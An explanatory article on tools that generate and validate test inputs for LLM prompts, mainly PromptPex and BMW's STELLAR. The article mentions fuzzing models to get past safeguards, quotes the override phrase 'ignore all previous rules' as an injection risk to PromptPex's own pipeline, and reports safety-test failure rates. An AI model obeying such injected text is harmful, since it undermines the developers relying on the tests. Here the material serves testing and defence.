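# Generating test cases for LLM prompts from their stated constraints, and checking that the tests are valid

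## What a test of a prompt is, and what makes its input valid

Testing a prompt means running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. A prompt is a written instruction to a large language model, a program that learned from large amounts of text and answers in text. Most people use a prompt once and read the reply, but developers also build prompts into software, where they stay for years and run on thousands of inputs that nobody on the team will ever read. These prompts might sort support messages or extract names from documents. Developers learn very little about them from trying a handful of examples by hand, and writing hundreds by hand is slow, so researchers have built tools to generate them. A *generator*, usually a language model, reads the prompt and produces test inputs. A *validator*, which may be a second model, a program or a person, then decides whether each input is one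 the prompt should handle.

### A prompt as a function

*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) points out that prompts inside software work much like functions in program code, which take an input, do one job and return an output. It gives the example of a part-of-speech prompt. The surrounding program fills in a sentence and one word from it. The prompt asks the model for the word's part of speech and lists 36 tags to choose from, including NN for a singular noun, JJ for an adjective and RB for an adverb. It also tells the model to "Return only the part of speech tag." The model should return "Unknown" if the word fits none of the listed tags and "CantAnswer" if it is unable to tag the word. The input "quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog; quick" should therefore produce only JJ. The two fallback answers work like an if-statement with an early return, and the code that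 receives the answer can look it up in a table, provided the answer is a bare tag.

The likeness weakens once the prompt runs, because a model has to interpret the prompt, and models differ. Sharma and colleagues report that OpenAI's older gpt-3.5 often put "Output:" in front of the tag. gpt-oss, their strongest *model under test* (the model that carries out the prompt during a test), usually returned the tag alone but sometimes added its reasoning. They trace the added reasoning to the phrase "only the tag", which may rule out any explanation or may merely tell the model to write NN instead of "noun".

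Newer versions of the same model can also behave unexpectedly. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check of successive versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some answers included explanatory text when the prompt had asked for only code, and one version produced JavaScript instead of Python. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a test the next day. The paper tentatively attributes this to an unannounced change by the provider, but ordinary variation between runs could explain a single failure just as well.

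That variation occurs even when the developer holds everything fixed. A model builds its answer one fragment of text at a time, often with deliberate randomness controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the model should always take the most likely fragment, yet cloud services do not guarantee identical outputs. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of stripping patient details from medical notes, attributes this to rounding differences in parallel arithmetic, requests that land on different hardware, and the way one changed fragment early in a long answer alters everything after it. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models in that study, did not accept a temperature setting.

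How much this matters depends on the task. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, put factual and arithmetic questions to four older or smaller models without deliberate randomness, and repeated runs differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 coding problems five times each. On average, 79.7% of the problems came out the same way all five times, and a model solved the rest only some of the time. Results vary far more on open-ended work. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly pick out the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments. On a scale from 0 (the same themes) to 1 (no theme in common), two runs differed by 0.765 on average. This figure is the baseline for a product of their own,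 so it warrants some caution. The output of a prompt with 38 permitted answers, like the part-of-speech prompt, presumably varies much less.

Small edits to a prompt can also change the output, and repeated runs of the same prompt do not reveal this. *When Stability Fails* (2026) compared two similarly worded prompts that asked for a ranked list of 20 genes from the same data. For some models the two lists barely overlapped, even when each prompt on its own gave nearly the same list every time. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which formats with the same meaning differed by up to 76 points of accuracy. *Brittlebench* (2026) found smaller effects. Rewordings and typing errors that preserve meaning can cut average performance by up to about 21%, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from typing errors alone.

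This changes what a failed test means. When a test of ordinary code used to pass and now fails, a recent change has broken something, which programmers call a regression. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier argument that, for systems built on language models, one failure is too little evidence and developers should track groups of related tests. De Martino, Broccia and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Engineering*, still list the definition of a regression as an open problem. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, proposes stating a prompt's obligations as rates, for example that at least 95% of outputs on a reference set of inputs have the required format. Such a rate depends on which inputs are in the set.

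### What a test can check

In programming, a *precondition* states what must be true of a function's input before it runs, and a *postcondition* states what must be true of its output afterwards. For the part-of-speech prompt, the precondition is that the input contains a natural-language sentence and a single word from it. The postcondition is that the output is a listed tag, "Unknown", or "CantAnswer", with no text around it. PromptPex, the test-generating tool of Sharma and colleagues, extracts both from the prompt's text. It writes the preconditions as an *input specification*, a plain-language list of what counts as valid input, and the postconditions as *output rules*, checkable statements about every output, whatever the input.

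A *test input* is one concrete case, such as "The researchers documented carefully; carefully". A conventional test pairs it with an *expected output*, here the tag RB, and compares that with what the model returns. This works for tags but not for a prompt that asks for a summary, because many different summaries would be fine, as *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains. Even for tags, somebody has to supply the right answer for every generated input. The common way to avoid both problems is *LLM-as-a-judge*, in which a language model is given the output and a description of what it should be like, and returns a verdict. Ma and colleagues add that developers need to monitor such a judge for inconsistency and bias.

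In PromptPex, the judge is given the prompt and the output but not the input. It can therefore check *compliance*, whether the output obeys the requirements stated in the prompt, but not *correctness*, whether the output is right for this particular input. Suppose the model answers NN for "quick" in the sentence about the fox. The output complies because NN is on the list and stands alone, but it is incorrect because "quick" is an adjective there. The answer "JJ, because it describes the fox" gives the correct tag but doesn't comply, because the prompt forbids extra text.

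This limitation is serious. The *non-compliance rate* is the share of tests whose output the compliance judge marks as violating the prompt, so a model that answered "Unknown" to every input would have a rate of zero. Sharma and colleagues accept this and tell developers to add their own tests with correct answers. The advantage of the compliance check is that it needs no answer key and still catches stray text around a tag, which the program receiving the answer may be unable to parse.

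### Three sets of inputs

Whether a test input is valid sounds like a question with one answer. In fact three different sets of inputs are in play.

- The *intended* set, I, holds the inputs the developer wants the prompt to handle. Part of it exists only in the developer's head or in the code around the prompt.
- The *described* set, D, holds the inputs that the prompt's text describes as belonging to the task.
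- The *accepted* set, A, holds the inputs that the validator lets through.

A *false rejection* is an input that the developer meant the prompt to handle but the validator discards, so it is in I but outside A. A *false acceptance* is an input in A but outside I. A validator usually has only the prompt's text, or an input specification that a model extracted from that text, to work from. Even if it reads the text perfectly, so that A equals the described set D, it will misjudge every input that is in only one of D and I.

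The part-of-speech prompt provides an example of this kind of false rejection. It specifies "a word" without mentioning compounds, but the input specification that PromptPex extracted requires a single word. Sharma and colleagues note that a developer might well consider "ice cream" valid. If so, a validator that correctly applies the specification will still reject "She bought ice cream; ice cream", and the developer won't learn how the model handles compounds.

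The input "The researchers documented carefully; careful" can lead to a false acceptance. The word "careful" does not occur in the sentence, so the input is outside both the intended and the described sets. But a program that only searches for the string "careful" will find it inside "carefully" and accept the input. If the model then replies that the word is missing, the compliance judge records a breach, and the developer may spend time investigating a failure that no proper caller could have caused.

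Research on prompts calls the gap between I and D underspecification. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define it as the omission of essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". They studied 60 output requirements across three tasks. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which is why developers can leave so much out and not notice. But after a model update, large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Their experiments did not cover unstated limits on inputs, but a validator judging "ice cream" also has to guess what the prompt leaves unstated, and another validator may guess differently.

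Even careful readers of a short prompt can be inconsistent about which inputs belong in D. In one passage, Sharma and colleagues say that made-up words, numbers and empty strings are outside the part-of-speech prompt's input domain. In another, they praise generated tests containing "shenative" and "zxylophone" as creative and inside the domain, but they count 12, which the baseline used as a word, as outside it. The prompt seems to support a wider domain than either passage does. It specifies what to return when no tag fits a word, which suggests that such words may arrive, and its list of tags includes CD, for cardinal numbers. Either verdict on "shenative" is defensible, and only the developer can say which is wrong.

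### Whether invalid inputs deserve tests

A developer can delete an input that a validator has marked invalid, or run it anyway. Sharma and colleagues argue that the valid tests are the valuable ones, because a failure on a valid input means something has to be fixed. If the model mishandles an invalid input, the developer can often reply that other code should have stopped it earlier, since prompts embedded in software, unlike chatbots, tend to sit behind such code. Where raw input does reach the system, they argue, the same input specification can be used to screen it. Their position reflects an older principle that a function must satisfy its postcondition only when its caller meets its precondition. They still see lesser uses for invalid inputs, which can test the screening code and expose gaps in the developer's assumptions about the input.

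The opposing view starts from the inputs that deployed systems receive. Dingler notes that software now fills prompts with untrusted text from users, and counts robustness to malformed or hostile input among the properties that matter. Fuzzing, a long-established way of testing programs, rests on the same premise. A fuzzer feeds a program many random or broken inputs and watches for crashes, on the assumption that any input that can arrive eventually will. Researchers have since used fuzzing on language models to search for inputs that get past a model's safeguards or inject new instructions. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason specific to language models. Ordinary software tends to stop on a bad input with an error message, whereas a language model tries to answer anyway, and the answer may be misleading or invented. For example, given "The dog barked;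 cat", a model may well return NN, and the calling program could not tell from that reply that it had sent a word from outside the sentence.

The screening argument looks weaker if a model applies the input specification to live traffic, because the model will let some invalid inputs through and turn away some real users with valid ones. Some invalid inputs will therefore reach the prompt in most systems that take raw text. But fuzzing does not fully apply to prompts either, because it relies on crashes, which are failures on any input, and a prompt does not crash. For example, the part-of-speech prompt never states the right answer for "The dog barked; cat". "CantAnswer" seems sensible, but NN also complies. A developer can still test whether the response follows the output rules, since these apply to any input and would be broken by, say, a paragraph of apology in place of a tag. It makes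 sense to run such tests where raw input can reach the prompt and to count their failures separately, because a pooled non-compliance rate would not show whether the prompt is flawed or a filter in front of it is missing.

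## How PromptPex turns a prompt into test inputs

PromptPex is named after Pex, an older Microsoft tool that analyses the code of a .NET program and computes inputs to test it with. A prompt has no code to analyse, so PromptPex has a language model read the prompt, dividing the work into separate calls with fixed instructions. Sharma and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, published the method in March 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026. The descriptions below follow the instructions printed in the appendices of the March version. In the revised experiments, OpenAI's gpt-5 extracts the specifications and writes the tests, and OpenAI's o4-mini checks the test inputs and the outputs.

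Each call receives only part of the available material:

| Step | What the model receives | What PromptPex withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the input specification | The prompt | Nothing, but the model must ignore what the prompt says about outputs |
| Extract the output rules | The prompt | Any actual input |
| Invert the rules | The output rules | The prompt and the input specification |
| Write the tests | The prompt, the input specification, and rules or inverse rules | Any label marking a rule as an inverse |
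| Check the test inputs | One test input and the input specification | The prompt and the output rules |
| Run the tests | The prompt with a test input filled in | Both specifications |
| Judge the outputs | The prompt and one output | The test input and both specifications |

### The input specification

The instructions for extracting the input specification ask what kind of thing the input is (a question, a piece of code, a whole blog post), what properties it has, and what restrictions apply, such as a maximum length. The model may write at most two rules for each component of the input. For the part-of-speech prompt it produced three lines, slightly shortened here:

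- The input is a sentence combined with a specific word from it.
- The sentence must be natural-language text.
- The word must be a single word from the sentence.

The model has to ignore outputs at this stage because considering them can lead it to exclude valid inputs. For example, it could easily exclude words for which the correct answer is "Unknown". To prevent this, Sharma and colleagues added an instruction that any corner case the prompt handles belongs to the input domain. In their example, a greeting is a valid input for a chatbot instructed to ignore greetings. By the same reasoning, "shenative" is a valid input for the part-of-speech prompt, and nothing in the three lines excludes it.

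The instruction does not stop the model from inventing other kinds of restrictions. In the tool's documentation, Sharma and colleagues log a complete run on a different prompt, which rates a customer's exchange with a support chatbot from 1 to 10. The extracted input specification forbids "images, links, or attachments", although the prompt mentions none of these. Links are text, and support chatbots often send them. A generator that follows this line will leave out exchanges with links, and a validator that applies it will reject them, just as the "single word" line excludes "ice cream".

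### Output rules and their inverses

The model extracts the output rules by reading the same prompt again and listing what a checker could verify "by just seeing the output". Each rule must be a specific, self-contained sentence that defines its own terms. It may describe the output but not how to produce it. If the prompt includes worked examples, the model must write rules that generalise beyond them.

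These requirements follow from how PromptPex uses the rules. A rule has to be concrete because a checker can't decide whether an output follows a vague one, such as "the answer should be good". It has to be independent of the other rules so that a checker can apply it alone and a generator can write tests for it alone. It must not mention the input because PromptPex checks whether an output complies with the rules, not whether it is correct.

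The part-of-speech prompt yielded four rules, again slightly shortened:

- The output must be only the tag, without additional text or formatting.
- If one of the listed tags fits the word, the output must be that tag alone.
- If none of the listed tags fits the word, the output should be "Unknown".
- If tagging the word is impossible for any reason, the output should be "CantAnswer".

Only the rule against additional text fully meets the tool's own standard. The others all begin with a condition on the word, which can't be checked from the output. If a model returns "Unknown", for example, the output doesn't show whether some tag would have fitted. Without the input, one can check only that the output is a listed tag or one of the two fallback answers. The rating prompt has the same problem, as one extracted rule requires a score of 1 if the conversation contains inappropriate content.

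An *inverse rule* is the opposite of an output rule. The call that writes inverse rules receives only the list of output rules. Its instructions are to contradict the meaning of each rule, write one inverse per rule, and "come up with smart edge case scenarios". In the paper's example, the rule requires the output to always be a tag, and the inverse requires the tag together with the name of the part of speech, so "NN, noun" instead of "NN".

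Inverse rules are meant to produce harder tests. A model will return a bare tag for almost any sentence, so finding an input on which it returns something else requires thinking about what might cause the error. In the paper's illustration, an inverse rule led to a test on the word "Play", which can take several tags, in the hope that the model would return more than one of them. A suitable input would be "Play stopped when the rain came; Play". The word is a noun there, but "Play" at the start of a sentence often begins a command, so a model might answer "NN or VB", which would violate the prompt.

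PromptPex inverts only the output rules, and the test inputs still have to follow the input specification. GitHub's *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator* (2025), which announced a command based on PromptPex, describes inverse rules as testing a prompt "with invalid inputs". That is misleading, because an ordinary sentence containing "Play" is a valid input.

An inverse rule's usefulness depends on how the model negates the original, and the documentation contains some poor negations. Sharma and colleagues list four inverses there for the part-of-speech prompt. One forbids additional text, which just repeats the original rule. Another forbids the word "Unknown" in the output. The original rule requires the output "Unknown" when no listed tag fits the word. A model can break this rule only when it is given such a word, so a good test needs one. The inverse drops this condition,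 so any everyday word satisfies it. For example, a model that correctly tags "aura" as NN has not written "Unknown".

The rating prompt had a better result because its inverse rule kept the condition: if the conversation contains inappropriate content, the score must never be 1. In the resulting test, a customer complains about a missing package, the chatbot replies, "This is your fault for not checking earlier", and the customer calls that rude. Readers could disagree about whether the reply is inappropriate, so the test targets a real weakness in the prompt.

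### Writing and checking the tests

The generator receives the prompt, the input specification, a list of rules, and the number of tests to write for each rule. It is instructed to first work out what an input consists of and which constraints apply, then write realistic inputs for which the output would show that the model follows the rule. The tests should range from typical to borderline cases without repeating each other. The generator also records an expected output and a reason for every test. According to the documentation, the tool requests three tests per rule by default, so four rules and their four inverses produce 24 tests in one round.

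PromptPex uses the same instructions to generate tests from rules and inverse rules. For an ordinary rule, the generator looks for an input that will make the model follow the prompt. For an inverse rule, it looks for one that may make the model violate the prompt, though the instructions don't have to state this aim. But the generator also has the prompt, so it can detect the contradiction. It evidently did in the logged run, because it gave "Expected error." as the expected output for every test from an inverse rule. Several of those tests are also quite mild. In one, a customer asks for an account balance, gets it, and says thanks. The run used the lowest effort setting and one test per rule, so it probably shows the method near its weakest.

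Sharma and colleagues print three tests for the part-of-speech prompt:

- An aura of mystery surrounded them; aura
- The researchers documented carefully; carefully
- This is such a unique perspective; such

A comment in the documentation presents the test on "such" as covering the "Unknown" case. This looks like a mistake, because "such" before "a" is normally a predeterminer in this tag set, and the prompt's list includes that tag (PDT). The mistake doesn't affect the compliance results, because the compliance judge ignores the expected outputs. It would matter if a developer copied those outputs into a conventional test suite.

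The file format can also spoil tests. The generator returns its tests as comma-separated values, so a comma inside a test must be inside quotation marks or it starts a new column. In the logged run, some commas apparently were not quoted. In one test, a customer asks "Where is my refund", the chatbot answers "you idiot?", and the customer replies that refunds typically take five to seven business days. The generator presumably wrote "Where is my refund, you idiot?" as the customer's line and the reply about refund times as the chatbot's, but the comma split the customer's line and pushed the rest into the wrong columns. Three of the run's twelve tests are damaged this way. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge occasional formatting trouble and plan a stricter output format.

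A separate validator call then receives one test input and the input specification. Its instructions forbid it to "speculate, infer, or make assumptions" about the prompt. It has to cite specific lines of the specification, explain its reasoning, and finish with "OK" or "ERR", so a developer who disagrees with a verdict can find the line responsible. But because the validator doesn't receive the prompt, it can't detect when a line of the specification has no basis in the prompt. It would probably also pass the scrambled refund test, because the specification for the rating prompt allows incomplete answers and errors.

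The generator and the validator also work from the same specification, so they share its mistakes. If the specification wrongly excludes "ice cream", the generator will avoid it and the validator will never check it. The paper reports that almost every generated test passed validation, which is about what one would expect given this overlap. The pass rate shows that the generator followed the specification, but it doesn't measure whether the specification was right.

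Developers can also have a model make existing tests more complex, which the documentation calls test expansion. In its example, "The quick fox leaped over 10 fences" becomes a long sentence about a quiet meadow and "ten tall, wooden fences". If the word to be tagged had been "10", the expanded test would be invalid because the longer sentence no longer contains that word. Expanded tests therefore need to be checked for validity again.

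Sharma and colleagues also tried replacing the model with ordinary code. They tried to compile the extracted specifications into programs and used Hypothesis, a library for testing software on random data, to sample up to 100 inputs per prompt. These tests need no model to judge the outputs. The approach failed for prompts with open-ended answers, such as a request to rewrite a paragraph more clearly, because a program can check only superficial features, such as whether all the names are still there. They add that random sampling tends to produce typical inputs, whereas inverse rules are meant to produce valid inputs near the limits of what the prompt allows.

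### Running the tests and judging the outputs

PromptPex inserts each test input into the prompt and sends the result to every model under test. The revised experiments used four models, from gpt-oss down to the very small llama3.2:1b. Each test ran once per model at a temperature of 1.0, so some failures might not recur on a second run. PromptPex now runs each test twice by default.

The compliance judge does not see the input, so it cannot work out the right tag itself and then grade the output against its own answer. Its instructions repeatedly say to skip any requirement that it cannot check without the input. It must decide only on "direct and explicit compliance", and like the validator, it gives its reasons before ending with "OK" or "ERR".

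PromptPex withholds the output rules from the judge for a different reason. Sharma and colleagues wanted to compare their tests with those of a simpler generator that never had the rules, and a judge given PromptPex's rules might have favoured PromptPex's tests. Without the rules, the judge can assess outputs from any source. Using o4-mini to judge tests written by gpt-5 is a similar precaution, since models tend to judge their own work leniently. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, however, that two models from one company may share some biases.

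Besides compliance, the current tool can check correctness in two ways. Developers can define their own metrics, which may use the prompt, the input and the output rules. They can also have a strong model write an expected output for every test, which PromptPex keeps only if other models score it highly enough on average.

Neither addition removes the dependence on a model's judgement. In the logged run, gpt-4o-mini rated one exchange in the required format, with an 8, a colon and one sentence of explanation. This output scored 90 out of 100 on one metric and 0 on another.

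### Why developers may edit both specifications

According to Microsoft's *Glossary*, model calls generate everything in the pipeline except the prompt. Later calls build on earlier ones, so an error in the input specification affects both the generator and the validator. A wrong output rule produces a wrong inverse rule, and PromptPex then generates tests for both. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* warns that the accuracy of rule extraction varies, especially with complex or idiomatic language, and that vague prompts give poorer results. PromptPex therefore lets developers correct the input specification and the output rules before it generates any tests.

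Developers also know things that no model could extract from the prompt. For example, the code around the part-of-speech prompt might always send its input in the form "sentence; word", and Sharma and colleagues suggest adding that format to the input specification. Developers can also give the model instructions for the extraction. In the documentation's example, they tell it to ignore a prompt's safety section because something else handles it.

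Reading the specifications can show developers which sentences of the prompt to rewrite, even if they change nothing in the specifications themselves. One of the paper's test prompts turns a user's description of a picture into a prompt for an image generator. It limits "each description" to 80 words, which could refer to the user's text or to the finished prompt. The model also mixed up input and output, listing the requirement to write in English among the input requirements when it applies to the output.

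Editing the input specification has a different effect from editing the output rules. If the developer changes "a single word" to "a word or compound" in the input specification, the generator can write tests with "ice cream" and the validator will accept them. If the developer adds an output rule that tags must be in capital letters, PromptPex will write tests for that rule, but the standard compliance judge never receives it and will still judge by the prompt, which doesn't mention capitals. To have outputs checked against the rule, the developer has to add it to the prompt or use a metric that uses the output rules.

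### The argument that the tests are exhaustive

Programmers often measure how thorough their tests are by the share of the code that the tests execute. Prompts have no such measure, because nobody can tell which sentence of a prompt a given input exercises. Sharma and colleagues use output rules as a substitute. They argue that because PromptPex writes tests for every rule, the tests are exhaustive if the rules completely cover the prompt. Linking tests to rules is useful in any case, because a developer who deletes a rule knows which tests to delete with it.

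The argument depends on the rules being complete, and Sharma and colleagues devised a check for this. They reduce the prompt to a short statement of its task, append the extracted output rules, and run this reconstructed prompt and the original on the same tests. If the rules have captured everything, the two should behave alike. As a measure of likeness, the paper uses the cosine similarity of their non-compliance rates:

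cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are presumably lists with one rate per model. This measure ignores the overall size of the rates. If the original prompt fails on 10, 20, 30 and 40% of tests with four models, and the reconstruction fails on 20, 40, 60 and 80%, the similarity is 1, even though the reconstruction fails twice as often. Two prompts with identical rates could also fail on entirely different tests. The paper's average score of 96.8% is therefore weak evidence that the rules are complete.

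Even if the rules were complete, the tests would not be exhaustive. Three tests per rule are a tiny sample of the sentences the rule applies to. The rules also deliberately leave out how the output should depend on the input, which is nearly the whole task for the part-of-speech prompt. A round of 24 tests cannot include even one word for each of the 36 tags. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that PromptPex cannot explore everything a prompt is supposed to do.

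The argument also leaves out interactions between rules. PromptPex aims each test at one rule, but the 4 rules of the part-of-speech prompt form 6 pairs, and the 7 rules of the rating prompt form 21. Some interactions are still tested because the judge checks every output against the whole prompt. For example, a test with "shenative", written for the "Unknown" rule, will also catch a model that adds an explanation. Other interactions go undetected. A made-up word arguably meets the conditions for both "Unknown" and "CantAnswer", and the prompt does not say which takes priority. A judge that doesn't see the input accepts either answer, so the conflict never appears in the results.

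Microsoft's *Scenarios* describes how a developer can add some variety to the tests by defining scenarios, such as users who write in English and users who write in French. PromptPex then writes tests for each pairing of a scenario with a rule. Using two languages doubles the number of tests, but PromptPex still doesn't deliberately combine two rules.

The tool's settings can cut coverage further. The logged run extracted seven rules for the rating prompt and wrote an inverse for each. The seventh rule, on how the score must reflect the customer's reaction, got no test because the run was limited to six rules. A separate limit of ten tests kept two of the twelve finished tests from running. These settings were for a quick demonstration, but a developer who relies on the exhaustiveness argument would have to check that no such limit applies.

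### Limits of scope

The paper restricts PromptPex to prompts with a single text input. That text may have several parts, such as the sentence and word in the part-of-speech prompt, but the tool treats them as one string. The rating prompt in the documentation, however, has separate fields for the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and the customer's reaction. An output also must not depend on the model's earlier outputs, which rules out testing a conversation over several turns. A developer can write earlier messages into the prompt as fixed text, but then PromptPex varies only what comes after them.

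PromptPex also cannot create the documents that many systems look up and add to a prompt before the model answers (retrieval-augmented generation). For a prompt that answers questions from a company's manual, for example, it generates only the question. A realistic test would also need the passages that a search of the manual returned, perhaps including irrelevant or contradictory ones.

PromptPex also has a security weakness because it pastes the prompt under test into its own instructions. A sentence in that prompt such as "ignore all previous rules" could disrupt the extraction, the test writing or the judging. Sharma and colleagues filter malicious inputs with a commercial safety service but say that some risk remains.

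Many newer systems fall outside these limits because they work in several steps and call other software. Microsoft has built a successor, Agent-Pex, for such systems. It takes its rules from an agent's instructions and checks records of the agent's actions against them.

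## Generating tests from declared features and from agent instructions

PromptPex uses a model to infer from the prompt which inputs are valid, and the model sometimes adds restrictions that aren't in the prompt, such as the ban on links in customer chats. People can instead declare the possible inputs themselves. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to test assistants that find restaurants, hospitals and other venues for drivers. The team, from BMW, the Technical University of Munich and the research institute fortiss, published the tool in January 2026 and a successor in September.

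### From a feature vector to a sentence

In STELLAR, people first write a list of *features*, each with a fixed set of values, before any test exists. Content features cover what the driver wants: the kind of venue, cuisine, price, rating, parking and payment. Style features cover how the driver asks, for example politely, in slang or indirectly. Perturbation features add the flaws of real speech and speech recognition, such as missing words, fillers like "hm", and words replaced by homophones. The team took the content features from the venue database and the style features from real user interactions and talks with BMW's experts.

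Choosing a value for each feature gives a *feature vector*, which is a plan for one test. The paper's example is ("bar", "italian", "rating:4", "tone:polite", "perturbation:none"). STELLAR inserts the vector into a template that contains ten sample requests and instructions for a language model to play a driver, sound human, use at most 12 words and take every content and style attribute into account. For this vector, the model wrote "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

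Random sampling can produce vectors that make no sense, such as ("car_repair", "italian", "rating:4"), which a model might turn into "Find an Italian car repair shop rated 4". To prevent this, STELLAR applies *constraint rules* before the model writes anything. One rule removes the food type from every car-repair request, leaving ("car_repair", "rating:4"), which the model can turn into "Find a car repair shop rated 4". Other rules remove both food type and price from requests for hospitals and museums, or stop a request from being both polite and very commanding.

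Like a validator, these rules help prevent invalid tests, but they act on the plan for an input rather than on the finished sentence. They can also rule out valid tests. A driver might well ask for a cheap museum, but the museum rule removes the price, so STELLAR never tests that request. STELLAR also doesn't test anything missing from the feature list. For example, BMW's assistant can answer questions about the car's manual, but the declared features cover only venue searches.

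### Searching for failures

The 13 navigation features allow 11,664,000 combinations, which would take almost two years to run at five seconds per test. STELLAR instead uses *evolutionary search*, which repeatedly modifies the tests that came closest to exposing a failure. It first runs 20 random vectors, scores the assistant's responses, and builds new vectors from the ones whose responses scored worst. Crossover swaps values between two vectors. For example, swapping the cuisines in ("restaurant", "italian", "rating:4") and ("bar", "german", "rating:5") gives a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5. Mutation changes values within one vector, such as "restaurant" to "bakery". The cycle continues for two or three hours, and STELLAR removes sentences that are nearly identical to earlier ones.

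Each navigation test receives two scores from 0 to 1 and fails if either is below 0.75. One score comes from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which rates the assistant's reply for relevance, directness and whether it offers a next step. A relevant reply that offers a next step but is very wordy would score 0.70 under the published weights and fail. The other score comes from comparing the venue the assistant returned with the one in the feature vector. This is an advantage over PromptPex's compliance check, because the vector also serves as an answer key. If it contains "italian" and the assistant returns a Chinese restaurant, a simple comparison reveals the error.

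A sensible request can be impossible to satisfy, as when a driver asks for an Italian bar rated 4 and the database contains none. Sorokin and colleagues therefore give an empty result full marks for content when no venue matches. They also don't count a test as a failure if its only fault is an inappropriate response to such a request. Otherwise, the failure count would partly measure gaps in the database. But the exclusion also hides some real failures, because drivers don't know what the database contains and will make these requests.

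The team tested an open-source navigation assistant, BMW's own assistant, and, in a separate safety study, six language models that received harmful requests. They compared STELLAR with three other methods:

- Random search draws feature vectors without using earlier results.
- T-wise testing systematically combines the values of any four features.
- ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works only for safety tests, goes through a table of feature combinations.

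In the same time, STELLAR found about 2.5 times more failures on average, and up to 4.3 times more. GPT-5-Chat, the most robust model, failed 27% of STELLAR's safety tests and 24% of its navigation tests.

A BMW testing expert reviewed nine types of failure from the company's assistant and considered all of them realistic. The expert had often seen six before, while two were new. In one of the new types, the assistant showed drivers internal text such as "You should apply the filter 'payment:card'". Another of the nine types was failed calls to the assistant, which may be unrelated to how the model handled the request.

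### Valid sentences and uncertain answers

Two domain experts who had not worked on STELLAR reviewed 50 generated navigation requests and gave an average validity rate of 93.5%. (They presumably used a finer scale than yes or no, since 100 yes-or-no verdicts would average to a whole percentage.) This check helped the team choose gpt-4o-mini as the generator. During the search, STELLAR discards empty sentences but doesn't check whether the others are valid. If the rate held throughout, a run of 1,000 tests would contain about 65 invalid inputs.

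Invalid inputs could be more common among the reported failures than among the 50 reviewed sentences, which came from a check of the generator and not from the failures that the search selected. Evolutionary search favours tests with low scores, and a sentence that doesn't match its own feature vector can score badly however well the assistant responds. If the generator leaves out "Italian", for example, the assistant may reasonably suggest a German bar, and the comparison will count this as an error.

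Errors by the judge can mislead the search in the same way. Against human labels, gpt-4o-mini reached an F1 score of 0.79 for safety and 0.71 for navigation. F1 accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, and a perfect judge would score 1. Random search used the same judge, but only STELLAR concentrated on inputs that had received low scores, so some of its advantage may come from finding inputs that the judge wrongly scored low.

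The successor gives concrete examples of doubtful tests. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, add a study of assistants that control lights, windows, temperature and seat heating. Its 18 features describe the state the car should be in after the request, and the team reports a validity rate of 96% for the generator. A BMW expert again judged all the failure types realistic, but several of the printed examples are hard to score:

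- "Turn the headlights and the reading light in front left and rear left" lacks the word "on". The paper counts it as a failure that the lights stayed off.
- One driver says "drop the temperature 25 degrees", and the assistant asks whether to set the cabin to 25°C. The paper calls this question unnecessary, but taken literally the driver asked for a drop *of* 25 degrees.
- One request asks for 28 degrees, although the declared range ends at 26.
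- In another example, the assistant closes the windows and turns off the headlights, supposedly without being asked. A longer version of the same request, printed with an identical reply, complains that the windows are "all wide open" and the headlights "blaring".

Drivers do talk like this, and STELLAR deliberately deletes words to imitate them, so most of these inputs may be valid. But the answer key comes from the feature vector, and the assistant receives only the sentence. If a crucial word is missing, the sentence may not contain enough information to determine the answer in the key. A validator that checks only whether a driver could say the sentence would not detect this.

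### Finding different failures

STELLAR's search concentrates on areas where it has already found failures, so hundreds of failing tests may have only a few causes. Its successor, STELLAR-D, keeps an archive of failing inputs and rewards new inputs for differing in meaning from them. It also regularly replaces some passing tests with new random ones. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each replacement and chooses the one furthest from the archive.

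Both versions find fewer failures than the original but more kinds of failure. On BMW's navigation assistant, STELLAR-D averaged 143 failures and STELLAR-DS 147, against 196 for the original. To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures from all the methods and took equally large samples from each method. Averaged over five systems, the original's sampled failures fell into 72% of the groups, STELLAR-D's into 77% and STELLAR-DS's into 78%. Random search also reached 78%, so the diversified search is no more varied than random search for the same number of failures, but it usually finds more failures in the same time.

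The new experiments also suggest that the advantage of guided search depends heavily on the system. On BMW's navigation assistant, the original STELLAR found only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many failures as the better of random search and T-wise testing. On BMW's car-control prototype, guided search was significantly better with just one of the three models.

### Extracting only what the instructions state

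A feature list suits single requests about venues, but an airline's customer-service agent may have to follow dozens of rules over a long conversation. An *agent* is a system in which a model works through several steps and calls tools, such as a function that cancels a reservation. In March 2026, Sharma, Barke and Zorn presented AgentPex, the successor to PromptPex for agents, in *Willful Disobedience*. AgentPex checks *traces*, which are records of the agent's messages and tool calls.

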